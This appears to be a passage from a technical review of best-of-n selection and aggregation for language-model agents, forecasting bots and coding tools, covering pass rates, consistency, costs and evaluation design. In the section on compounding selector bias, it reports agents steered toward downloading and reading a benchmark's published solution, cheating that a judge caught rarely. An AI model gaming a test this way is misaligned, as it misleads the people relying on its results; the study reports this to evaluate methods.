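Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level best-of-n on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two models, K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, proposed four or eight actions per turn. A selector, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then picked the action it judged most likely to make real progress. The selector was given the task, the history and the proposed actions, but not the reasoning behind them. Each setting had four attempts per task. The pass rates below are averages over the two selectors.

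| Generator | Actions proposed per turn | Pass rate | Turns per attempt | Output tokens, relative to one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Sampling eight actions instead of four increased passes only when Kimi-K3 selected for Qwen3.6, from 189 to 207 out of 356 attempts. Passes fell slightly in the other three combinations.

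Attempts became 40% to 50% shorter because the selectors tended to pick actions that edited or tested something over actions that only read files. They also tended to pick long commands that chained several steps, and usually avoided repeating a command that had just failed. K2-Horizon's own output rose less than fivefold, even with eight proposals per turn, because the attempts were shorter.

In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a program that behaved exactly like a compiled one. By turn 47 it had worked out the method, but six of its eight proposals continued to analyse the original, one checked whether Python was available, and only one started writing the program. Kimi-K3 picked that last proposal, and the attempt passed, whereas all four attempts without selection had failed. Choosing the most common kind of action would have meant continuing the analysis.

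Consensus would have done better in another task, which asked Qwen3.6 to merge user data and label each value by its source. Six of the eight proposed scripts used the required labels, such as "source_a". Kimi-K3 chose a script that shortened the labels to "a", "b" and "c", partly because that proposal also ran the script immediately. The attempt failed, although Qwen3.6 passed all four attempts without selection.

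Selecting at every turn can also compound a selector's bias, as applying quantilization at each step does. In one attempt, Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek repeatedly picked actions that led to the benchmark's published solution, first trying to access the repository, then downloading it and reading the answer. A judge model found such cheating in only 0.7% of passing attempts with selection and 0.9% without.

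### Consistency over repeated attempts

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent is dependable, so Bhandari and colleagues also report consistency@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least k of its four attempts. Consistency@1 is the same as pass@4, and consistency@4 is the share of tasks solved in all four attempts. The average of the four values equals the mean pass rate, because a task solved three times, for example, counts towards three of them.

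Two agents can both have a mean pass rate of 50% even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance of solving each one.

| Agent | At least 1 of 4 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even chance on every task | 94% | 69% | 31% | 6% |

Selection can help the second agent much more than the first, because almost every set of four attempts by the second agent contains a success. Improving the first agent requires a better model or better instructions.

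Turn-level selection raised consistency above the baseline at every k for both generators. It made attempts succeed more often on tasks the generator could already solve, but the generator's abilities still limited how many tasks it could solve at all. Consistency here refers only to success, so two passing attempts can still produce quite different programs.

### When the selector is the stronger model

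One objection to these results is that the selectors were better at the tasks than the models they helped. Bhandari and colleagues put Kimi-K3's pass rate on the benchmark at about 88% and give figures between 82% and 90% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the best result with selection was 78%. A user with access to either selector would probably do better to give it the whole task. Using the stronger model only to select doesn't obviously save much computation either. Kimi-K3 wrote 67,000 to 69,000 tokens per attempt when selecting for K2-Horizon, nearly as many as the 72,000 K2-Horizon wrote alone. When selecting for Qwen3.6, it wrote 89,000 to 98,000, far more than the 50,000 Qwen3.6 wrote alone.

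*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) is a better test because it includes a model that selects among its own proposals. The study used TMAX-9B, a small model trained for terminal tasks, to generate proposals, and tested it on an easier benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. The selector either saw all the proposals in one list or compared them in pairs.

| Selector | Pass rate, 4 actions per turn | Pass rate, 8 actions per turn |
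|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B, from a list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, in pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, in pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from a list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without selection, TMAX-9B passed 50.0% of the time. Choosing from a list of eight actions proposed by TMAX-9B raised the pass rate by 18 points when GPT-5.6 Sol chose, but by only one point when TMAX-9B chose, so most of the benefit in this setting came from the stronger selector. But the good actions were among TMAX-9B's own proposals, and it recovered about a quarter of the 18 points by itself when it compared the proposals in pairs, which took 28 comparisons per turn instead of one.

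Selection by the same model also raised the average pass rate in six of seven further combinations of model, benchmark and agent software, and left it unchanged in the other. The largest model, Nemotron3 Ultra with 550 billion parameters, improved from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kwok and colleagues report similar gains from their scoring method. With nine proposals per step, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

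A selector can improve results even when it is weaker than the generator. In Kwok's main Terminal-Bench experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.5, chose among GPT-5.5's finished attempts and beat GPT-5.5's average. It could read the error messages and test results from those attempts, so it didn't have to solve the tasks itself. A turn-level selector compares actions before they run, so it has no such evidence. After TMAX-9B was trained on Sol's choices, about two-thirds of its remaining clear mistakes involved misjudging what a command would do or whether it could run.

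### Combining both levels

Kang and colleagues also selected at both levels. TMAX models of three sizes made three attempts at each task and then chose one attempt. They did this both with and without turn-level selection during the attempts. In the first four rows, each model made all its own selections.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
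| Single attempt | 38.8% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 1 |
| Best of 3 attempts | 34.7% | 55.1% | 73.5% | 3 |
| Best of 8 actions at each turn | 41.5% | 54.8% | 73.1% | 1 |
| Both | 39.8% | 61.2% | 77.6% | 3 |
| Both, with action selection trained on Sol's comparisons | 46.9% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 3 |

For the two larger models, using both kinds of selection together produced a gain roughly equal to or greater than the sum of their separate gains. Drawing more attempts was less effective than adding turn-level selection. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 59.2% with seven attempts and no turn-level selection, less than it reached with three attempts and both kinds of selection.

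The smallest model did worse when it chose among three attempts than when it made only one. Choosing at random would have left its pass rate at about 38.8%, so it chose worse than random, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The same model gained from choosing between individual actions, perhaps because two short commands are easier to compare than two long trajectories.

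### Comparing one aspect at a time

Selectors can also judge several qualities separately. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament in which five prompted judges compare two candidates, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the software assigns its vote at random. The candidate with more votes advances. Choosing among eight candidates takes seven matches and 70 judgements.

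The experiments covered mathematics, difficult exam questions and chess, where each candidate is a single answer. The tournament method, in which five judges each assess a different aspect of the answers, had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-5.2 reached 26.9% with a majority vote, 36.6% when the same five judges approved or rejected each answer separately, and 39.8% with the tournament method. Replacing the five judges with five votes from one general judge gave 31.2%. Judges that look for different faults probably share fewer errors than repeated runs of one judge.

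The method also lets a user change what counts as better without drawing new candidates. Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and gave its vote a weight of up to three. If the other five judges vote three to two for answer A, a conciseness vote of weight two for B makes B win four to three. If all five vote for A, even a weight of three can't change the result. At a weight of three, the selected solutions became 8% to 16% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems in any setting. Adding a judge for aggressive chess play increased the number of selected checks and captures by 36% to 42%.

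The agent experiments above had no such way to include a user's preferences. Their selectors chose attempts for progress or correctness, and hidden tests scored their choices. Two attempts can both pass even if one changes two files and the other rewrites twenty. The long, chained commands that Bhandari's selectors preferred may suit a user who leaves an agent to work alone, but annoy one who approves every command. Bhandari and colleagues had a judge look for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, and found less looping and fewer retries without a diagnosis. But the judge was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two selectors, and it applied the same standards for every user. Adding a judge that favours small, easily reviewed changes could make an agent's selections reflect a particular user's preference, but Guan and Du's evidence for this kind of steering comes only from single answers.

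## What deployed systems and everyday use show

In everyday use, people choose a selection rule to suit their budget, tools and time, whereas in the experiments described so far researchers assigned the rule for each task. Records of everyday use cover real tasks and the reviewing that people still have to do after selection. They are weaker evidence than experiments about whether aggregation or selection improves results, because people who use these methods may also have better models or put in more effort.

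### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to forecast real events. In *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, Wilson and Bash (2025) analysed a tournament with 96 bots and 348 questions. Metaculus ran 42 of the bots, and outside makers entered the other 54.

Nineteen prize-winning makers then answered a survey about their methods. Those who took the median or mean of several forecasts scored an average of 1,799 points more than those who used a single forecast (95% confidence interval 1,017 to 2,582). By comparison, first and second place were 1,419 points apart. Of the practices Metaculus compared, only testing a bot on custom questions was associated with a larger difference, 2,216 points.

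Metaculus repeated the survey after later tournaments. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers Fall 2025, and *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers Spring 2026.

| Tournament | Makers in the analysis | Result for aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 19, all prize winners | 1,799 points higher |
| Fall 2025 | 39, including 29 prize winners | 86% of winners aggregated |
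| Spring 2026 | 48, including 30 prize winners | Correlation with score of −0.19 |

The Fall figure can't show an advantage by itself, since the practice may be just as common among losing bots. The Spring correlation comes from only 41 bots and could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.13. None of the 33 features that Metaculus tested that season had a statistically significant relationship with performance.

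Better teams may simply aggregate more forecasts. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), winners in Fall 2025 averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for non-winners, and usually divided them among research, forecasting, critique and aggregation. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half about $0.50. Teams that pay for several forecasts often pay for better research too.

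A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose aggregation has no effect. Half the makers are experienced and average 4,000 points, while the other half average 1,000. If 90% of the experienced makers aggregate but only 30% of the others do, the makers who aggregate average 3,250 points and the rest average 1,375. That gap of 1,875 points is slightly larger than the one Metaculus found.

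Surveying only prize winners can cause the opposite error and hide part of a real benefit of aggregating, because makers who won without it probably had other strengths.

Metaculus's own bots show more clearly that combining several forecasts may not make up for a weak model. They all used the same prompt and combined five forecasts per question, but ran on different models. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot with OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96, and the one with the older GPT-4o came 82nd. Repetition may matter more when models are closer in ability. One bot maker reported that five runs of o4-mini easily beat one run of o1, the model behind the previous tournament's winner.

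### Combining the bots' forecasts

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* includes a comparison that doesn't depend on which makers chose to aggregate. Metaculus combined the forecasts that the best bots had already submitted in Spring 2026, using the median for yes-or-no questions and the mean for numerical ones. It then compared these teams with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The score for each question is

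100 · ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where p is the probability, or probability density for a numerical question, that each side gave to the actual outcome. Zero means that the two sides did equally well.

The best bot alone averaged −4.51, meaning it typically gave the outcome a probability about 4% lower than the professionals did. Teams of two to ten bots averaged around −2. Performance declined beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new bot tended to be weaker than those already in the team.

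These differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the ten-bot team alone runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Bots from different makers also use different models and research, so several runs of one bot would probably gain less.

Accounts from makers of forecasting bots suggest that a plain median is hard to improve on. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, came 11th out of 173 and by default takes the median of forecasts from several models. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one maker says they had Claude Opus combine the forecasts but turned this off because it wasn't reliably better than a median. Another maker came 20th in the Fall with a simple committee of three forecasts, then added research steps, corrections and a new way of combining forecasts, and fell to about 63rd. Because that maker changed many things at once, the new combining method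 may not have caused the drop.

A third bot maker averaged the forecasts of three or four cheap models from different companies. When the maker added an expensive model, it used up the daily budget in about four questions, and the bot's forecasts then silently defaulted to 50%.

### Running an agent twice

FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* recommends repeated runs for research and coding as well as forecasting. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the method, because its app often runs several agents. In its test, two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a Brier score of 0.130 on the same 1,367 questions. Averaging those two runs with one run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.125.

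The post doesn't give a score for the mean of just the two Opus runs, so the benefit of running the same agent twice is unclear. FutureSearch's best forecaster beat a single Opus agent by 0.011, but the company credits other techniques for part of that lead. The mean of four runs gained 0.005, just under half as much.

One of the questions was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed environmental bill by the end of the year. The bill passed, but the first Opus run, which used its searches to look up the bill's number and procedural status, had forecast 30%. The second found that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave politicians a reason to act, and forecast 35%.

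Averaging barely helped here. The two forecasts had Brier scores of 0.490 and 0.423, and their mean, 32.5%, scored 0.456, almost halfway between. The second run was useful mainly for the fact about the summit. A reviewer who read both reports could have used that fact to go well above 35%, much as Bridgewater's agent researched the points on which its forecasts disagreed.

### Letting a person choose the code

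Voratiq makes an open-source tool that gives the same programming task to several agents, and uses it to build its own software. The agents work in parallel, and the firm reviews the results and merges the best one into its code. In its logs, using three agents instead of one roughly doubled the chance that the results included the preferred one. The firm benefits if people believe that running several agents is worthwhile.

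This evidence comes from users choosing among different models, or among different settings of one model. It doesn't show what three draws from a single model would achieve. The user also knows the project and has to keep working with the code, so they may judge the outputs much better than a general reward model would.

The doubling doesn't measure how much better the code became either. If six agents always wrote identical code and a reviewer picked one at random, a single agent would be picked one time in six, while a pool of three would include the pick half the time. The chance would triple with no improvement in quality. To measure the benefit, the firm would also need to know how much worse the first agent's code was when the reviewer picked another agent's.

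The records come from real work, including new features, bug fixes and changes that span many files. But most of the tasks are in TypeScript or Python and come from one firm. Voratiq's public ratings also combine its merge decisions with reviews in which agents rank one another's code, so they don't reflect only what people preferred.

### Products that generate several attempts

Several coding products now have this kind of selection built in. OpenAI was testing it in its coding agent, Codex, in June 2025 (Gülen, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, 2025). Codex's command-line version has a setting for one to four parallel attempts, which *Codex Cloud Task Application* (Vaughan, 2026) describes as best-of-n.

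Cursor, a code editor, has a command that gives one task to several models, each working in a separate copy of the code. Another agent comments on the results, according to Cursor's announcement, and the user picks one. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* documents a tool for coordinating coding agents in which software picks the result. Software also picks the result in Codebuff, a coding assistant whose selector has a public definition.

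| Product | Candidate pool | Who chooses | Published basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Up to four attempts by Codex | The user | The user's own judgement |
| Cursor | One attempt by each of several models | The user, with an agent's comments | The user's own judgement |
| Bernstein | As many attempts as the user requests | Software | Tests, code-style checks, size of the change and a model judge |
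| Codebuff | Several proposed implementations | A prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The selector's model, inputs and output format |

In Codex and Cursor, the "best" output is therefore the one the user prefers. Codebuff's selector receives the conversation and the text of each implementation, and returns the label of one. Its only tool is for returning that label, so it can't run the code, and its choice depends on how well it can predict a program's behaviour by reading it. Some selectors in the agent experiments did this poorly.

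Bernstein's documentation recommends several parallel attempts for ambiguous tasks, on the grounds that an agent retrying in sequence may repeat the same wrong assumption. Parallel attempts can still share that assumption. Even if one attempt interprets the task correctly, selecting it requires knowing which interpretation the user meant. Asking the user a short question would often be more reliable.

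None of the four products returns a central candidate, although forecasting bots commonly use medians and means. The difference makes sense because a median of probabilities is very easy to compute, while programs can be compared by running tests.

Other tools combine outputs instead of choosing one. Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents* suggests giving the same task to Claude Code and Copilot, then combining the best parts of both results. Quarkus' *Parallel voting and adaptive model selection* describes a feature of LangChain4j, a Java library, that sends one input to several evaluator agents at once and merges their assessments.

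### The work of reviewing

When the user has to pick the best output, each extra attempt gives them more to read. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests starting a batch of tasks before the morning coffee, with two attempts at each. With three to five tasks, the developer would have six to ten sets of changes to compare, or twelve to twenty at four attempts per task.

In the Cursor forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents*, one user asks how running multiple agents is useful, and another still doesn't see the value after a reply explains that it lets people compare models' solutions. FutureSearch warns that running an agent twice requires a person or another agent to check whether one result contains something important that the other missed.

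Whether reading the attempts saves time depends on how the user does it. In this invented example, reading an attempt takes 10 minutes, 70% of attempts are usable, and the developer needs an hour to fix the code if no attempt is usable. The last column is for an agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks.

| Method | Average time, independent failures | Average time, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
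| One attempt | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Three attempts, read all | 32 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Three attempts, stop at the first usable one | 16 minutes | 34 minutes |

Reading all three attempts takes longer than using a single one, even when failures are independent, so it makes sense only if the developer values getting the best of several usable versions. Stopping at the first usable version saves time when failures are independent but gives up most of the chance to find the best one. If the agent fails on the same tasks every time, both methods waste effort.

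Tests can reduce the number of attempts a developer has to read. Vaughan gives a script that saves an attempt if it passes the project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. But if several attempts pass, the tests can't show which one the developer would find easiest to maintain.

Outputs are easier to compare when their results are visible. A talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer describes Cursor users previewing interfaces built by different models before choosing one. A user can often tell at a glance which of three login pages they like, but they still have to check that it works.

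## What the extra draws cost and how to compare rules fairly

Repeated sampling takes more than a reviewer's time. Users also pay for the tokens in every draw and for any scoring, and they wait longer for an answer. A fair comparison of selection rules has to count the time and money each one takes, because the money spent on five draws and a judge might instead buy one run of a stronger model.

### What a candidate pool costs

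Providers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Many also discount cached input, which is text that they have recently processed and kept in memory. For a prompt of P tokens and n outputs with an average of L tokens, the cost is

a·P + (n−1)·c·P + n·b·L + S

where a, c and b are the prices of an input token, a cached input token and an output token, and S is the cost of scoring. The first draw pays the full price for the prompt, and the others pay the cached price.

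Suppose that an input token costs 1 unit, a cached one 0.1 and an output token 5. The prompt has 20,000 tokens, perhaps a contract with a question about it, and each output has 2,000. One draw costs 20,000 + 10,000 = 30,000 units. Five draws, with the prompt cached after the first, cost 20,000 + 8,000 + 50,000 = 78,000 units, or 2.6 times as much. If a judge reads the prompt and all five outputs and writes 500 tokens, it adds 20,000 + 10,000 + 2,500 = 32,500 units, which brings the total to 3.7 times the cost of one draw.

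| Method | Cost relative to one draw |
|---|---|
| Median of five numbers | 2.6 |
| Best-of-5, judged by the same model with the prompt still cached | 3.1 |
| Best-of-5, separate judge | 3.7 |
| Five draws without a cache discount, no judge | 5.0 |
| Best-of-5, separate judge that compares every pair | 6.0 |

Taking a median of numbers needs no judge, and ordinary software can sort five numbers with almost no compute. A majority vote on short answers takes just as little. Judging every pair of five outputs takes ten judgements, which together use more compute than the draws.

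The cache discount helps mainly when the prompt is long and the outputs are short. With a 1,000-token prompt and 10,000 output tokens per draw, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, five draws cost 4.9 times as much as one.

The delay depends on whether the draws run at the same time. If a draw takes 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5, five draws in sequence take 100 seconds. Five in parallel take about 26, because the user has to wait for the slowest. A judge adds its own time in either case.

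### Stopping when the answers agree

Many questions don't need the full number of draws. If the first few answers to a question are the same, further votes are unlikely to change the result, so the software can stop early and save the remaining draws for harder questions.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a stopping rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. It uses only the vote counts of the two most common answers so far, and initially assumes that every value of the leader's true share of the votes between them is equally likely. With v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the share follows a Beta(v₁+1, v₂+1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a threshold. This probability is 93.8% after three identical answers and 96.9% after four. At a threshold of 95%, sampling stops after four identical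 answers, or at six votes to one if a single answer differs.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) uses a more general version. Despite the title, its rule is a majority vote, and the infinity sign refers to the result of a vote with unlimited draws. After each draw, the software estimates the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes support the leading answer as the model's most common one. The estimate accounts for every answer seen so far and the chance that a new one will appear. The software stops drawing when the factor is high enough or it reaches a maximum number of draws.

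In tests on competition mathematics with GPT-OSS-20B, the rule was as accurate with an average of 3 draws per problem as always taking 10, and as accurate with an average of about 10 as always taking 100. The saving in tokens was smaller than the saving in draws, because the problems on which the rule stops early tend to have shorter answers.

Early stopping doesn't correct errors that the draws share. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, sampling still stops after four draws. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because the software checks it after every draw, and each check gives a false leader (an answer that is ahead only by chance) another opportunity to pass. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a rule that keeps the chance of stopping on a false leader below 5%, however often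 it checks. That rule can't stop before 53 identical answers, so it saves no draws for someone who planned to take only 20.

Deciding beforehand whether a question needs a vote can save more computation than stopping a vote early. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that stopping after two draws instead of five saves at most a factor of 2.5, whereas skipping the vote saves its whole budget. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, estimate a question's difficulty from the token probabilities early in a response and draw more responses for harder questions. They also weight the votes by the model's certainty near the end of each response. Compared with a plain vote over 256 responses, this method raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% with 17.6% of the tokens. That is still about as many tokens as 45 responses per question, so the method would save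 nothing for a user who had planned to draw ten.

A customer who pays by the token should ideally run the stopping rule on their own computer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate more answers than the rule requires and make each one look necessary.

All these rules rely on a vote, so they don't work for essays. Best-of-n can stop early if the scorer is a pass-or-fail test, because the test scores all passing outputs equally. If half of all draws pass, stopping at the first success, with a limit of five draws, takes 1.9 draws on average and has the same 97% chance of finding a passing output as always drawing five.

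### Dropping weak candidates early

Software can also save money by abandoning some drafts early. In speculative rejection, which *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) describes, a reward model scores the unfinished drafts and the software stops those with low scores. If ten drafts would each run to 2,000 tokens, and the software stops all but the best three after 500 tokens, it generates 9,500 tokens instead of 20,000.

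Early rejection can discard a draft that opens weakly but would have ended well. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) treats a draft's final reward as the sum of small rewards for each token. If these rewards are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the partial and final scores is the square root of the fraction written, or 0.5 after a quarter of the draft and 0.71 after half. Even a good scorer is therefore less accurate when it judges unfinished drafts, and early rejection works poorly for texts such as jokes, whose value depends on the last line.

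Another approach, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), uses the model's own confidence to decide when to stop an attempt. It first completes a few attempts at a problem and uses them to set a threshold. It then stops any later attempt whose average confidence over a stretch of recent tokens falls below that threshold.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) found that early stopping may be no better than drawing fewer attempts. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. At half the full compute budget, voting over fewer attempts correctly answered 90.0% of the competition problems, compared with 88.4% for the best early-stopping rule. On easier school problems, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another at moderate budgets.

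The confidence score mainly measured the length of an attempt. Confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer attempt has more chances to reach a low point. Wrong attempts also tend to be longer, which made the score look informative, but it did no better than chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length. The gains reported for the original method came from much larger models and harder problems, where the result may differ. There was also little to gain on the competition problems here, since a vote over all 16 attempts was right on 92.0% of them and at least one attempt was right on 92.5%.

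Agents offer larger savings because a failing attempt can continue for a long time. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict whether a coding attempt would fail. The monitor first checks an attempt at the fifth step and then at every third step after that, reading the three most recent actions and their results. If the predicted risk is too high, the software stops the attempt. Liang and colleagues divided the total cost, including monitoring, by the number of tasks still solved.

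| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Successful attempts kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | Small trained models | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 91.8% | +116.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Small trained models | 100% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 as judge | 95.7% | +34.7% |
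| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | Small trained models | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Small trained models | 91.6% | −30.6% |

Claude Opus 5 predicted failures better than any other monitor, but its checks cost more than the work they prevented. A lower cost per solved task can also come with a serious drop in the number of tasks solved. In the fifth row, total spending fell by about 45%, but the agent solved 28% fewer tasks.

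When several attempts run in parallel, it matters less if a monitor stops some that would have succeeded. If each attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of three succeeds 87.5% of the time. A monitor that wrongly stops 8% of successful attempts lowers this only to 84%.

Draws can also share part of their work. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) first writes one answer by greedy decoding, then samples alternative continuations from chosen points in it. Its accuracy was comparable to voting over separate answers, but it used 7% to 30% fewer tokens and took 38% to 57% less time to run. Draws with a common opening share any mistake in that opening, however, so they are probably less useful as independent votes.

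### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer who uses best-of-n on every request can train the model so that a single draw resembles the winner of n. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive a training objective for this. A simplified form of it is

(n−1)·E[log u] − divergence from the original model

where u is the share of the original model's draws that score lower than the output. If scores never tie, the distribution that maximises this multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to u^(n−1), exactly as best-of-n does. Like best-of-n itself, the objective uses only the order of the scores.

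Amini and colleagues tested their method by getting a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. Ordinary best-of-n gave the best balance between high scores and closeness to the original model. Among the trained models, theirs came closest to matching it, while the model fine-tuned on the outputs best-of-n selected did poorly.

If the model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly in the first round of training, taking the best of four of its draws in a second round is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. Over-optimisation can therefore build up from round to round even though each pool is small. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to keep best-of-n and train the model to produce better pools. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because variety gives the scorer more to choose from.

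Imitation doesn't always match best-of-n. In the robot-control experiments of *Generative Value Classifier* (2026), a trained imitator eventually matched best-of-n's 96% success rate on one task. On a puzzle task, it peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n reached 40%. According to the study, best-of-n can only pick actions that the original model proposes, which protects it from some of the scorer's worst errors.

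The savings also have to cover the cost of training. In the earlier price example, replacing best-of-5 and a separate judge with one draw saves 2.7 times the cost of a draw on each request. If training costs as much as a million draws, the savings cover it after about 370,000 requests. The trained model is also less flexible than a judge, because its developer built one scorer's standard into it.

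### Giving every rule the same pools

Random variation between draws can easily exceed the difference between two rules, as the two single-forecast baselines in Bridgewater's experiments showed. A fair test therefore gives every rule the same candidate pools, so that a lucky pool helps all of them.

One large pool per prompt is also enough to study different values of n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, average the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of size n. Software doesn't have to list the subsets. If no scores tie, the draw with the r-th lowest score in a pool of M wins with probability

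C(r−1, n−1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of 20, the top-scoring draw wins 25% of the subsets of five, the second 20% and the third 15%. Averaging the users' ratings with these weights gives the expected rating for best-of-5. For a median or a central candidate, the software can apply the rule to a few thousand random subsets. The subsets overlap heavily, so adding more of them makes the results smoother but is no substitute for more prompts.

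Schweisthal and colleagues also show how to estimate user ratings of best-of-n outputs when users have rated only one draw per prompt. They weight each rating by the probability that best-of-n would return that draw, divided by the probability that a single draw would produce it, and use predicted ratings to reduce the noise. The estimates become imprecise for large pools because a few top-ranked draws carry almost all the weight. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval was nearly nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

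### Grading with something other than the scorer

A fair test can't grade an output with the same scorer that selected it, because over-optimisation doesn't show up in that scorer's own scores. When Schweisthal and colleagues tested three language models on school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising with n after their accuracy had begun to fall.

They propose a cautious way to choose n from separate ratings. For each candidate n, the developer calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, then picks the n with the highest bound, or uses one draw if no bound is above zero. The bounds have to allow for the number of values tested, because the best of many noisy estimates is often high by chance. With one model and a weak scorer, this rule led to harmful choices less often than picking the n with the highest estimated accuracy.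 Always using 256 draws was often harmful.

When the goal is to suit particular people, those people are the best graders. Simulated users can get the size of an effect badly wrong. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) compared a model's predictions with 417 real experiments on news headlines. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, with ten predictions averaged per headline, predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Adjusting the predictions brought them within the margin of error, but the adjustment required human data.

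Users should judge outputs for their own requests, in random order and without knowing which rule chose each output. If two rules choose the same draw, evaluators can record a tie without asking anyone. With pools of five, two rules that choose independently choose the same draw one time in five.

Users could also rate every candidate in a pool. This takes longer, but one set of ratings is then enough to evaluate every rule that picks a candidate, including oracle selection. Because people rate inconsistently, the highest of several ratings is partly luck, so the user should rate that candidate again before it counts as the oracle's result.

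### Baselines at the same budget

Two rules with the same number of draws can differ greatly in cost. In the price example, best-of-5 with a separate judge costs 3.7 times as much as one draw, and a median of seven numbers costs 3.4 times as much, so a test with equal budgets would compare these two. The money spent on best-of-5 would also pay for one run of a model whose tokens cost 3.7 times as much.

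| What to include | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A random pick from each pool | The benefit of selection itself |
| One draw with the user's preferences in the prompt | Whether steering is enough |
| One run of a stronger model at a similar cost | Whether the money is better spent elsewhere |
| Oracle selection | How much any rule that picks one candidate could gain |

In simulations of individual tastes, one steered draw did better than a response selected from ten unsteered ones. The test should therefore also apply each rule to pools of steered draws.

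Komiyama and colleagues include a random pick and oracle selection in a comparison on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. GPT-OSS-20B wrote five answers to each problem.

| Rule | Accuracy | Share of oracle gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 76.3% | 0% |
| The model's own token confidence | 75.8% | −3% |
| Best of five, three reward models | 79.8% to 80.0% | 24% to 25% |
| Best of five, judge shown the whole set | 81.3% | 34% |
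| Best of five, judge in a knockout tournament | 82.9% | 45% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 62% |
| Oracle selection | 91.0% | 100% |

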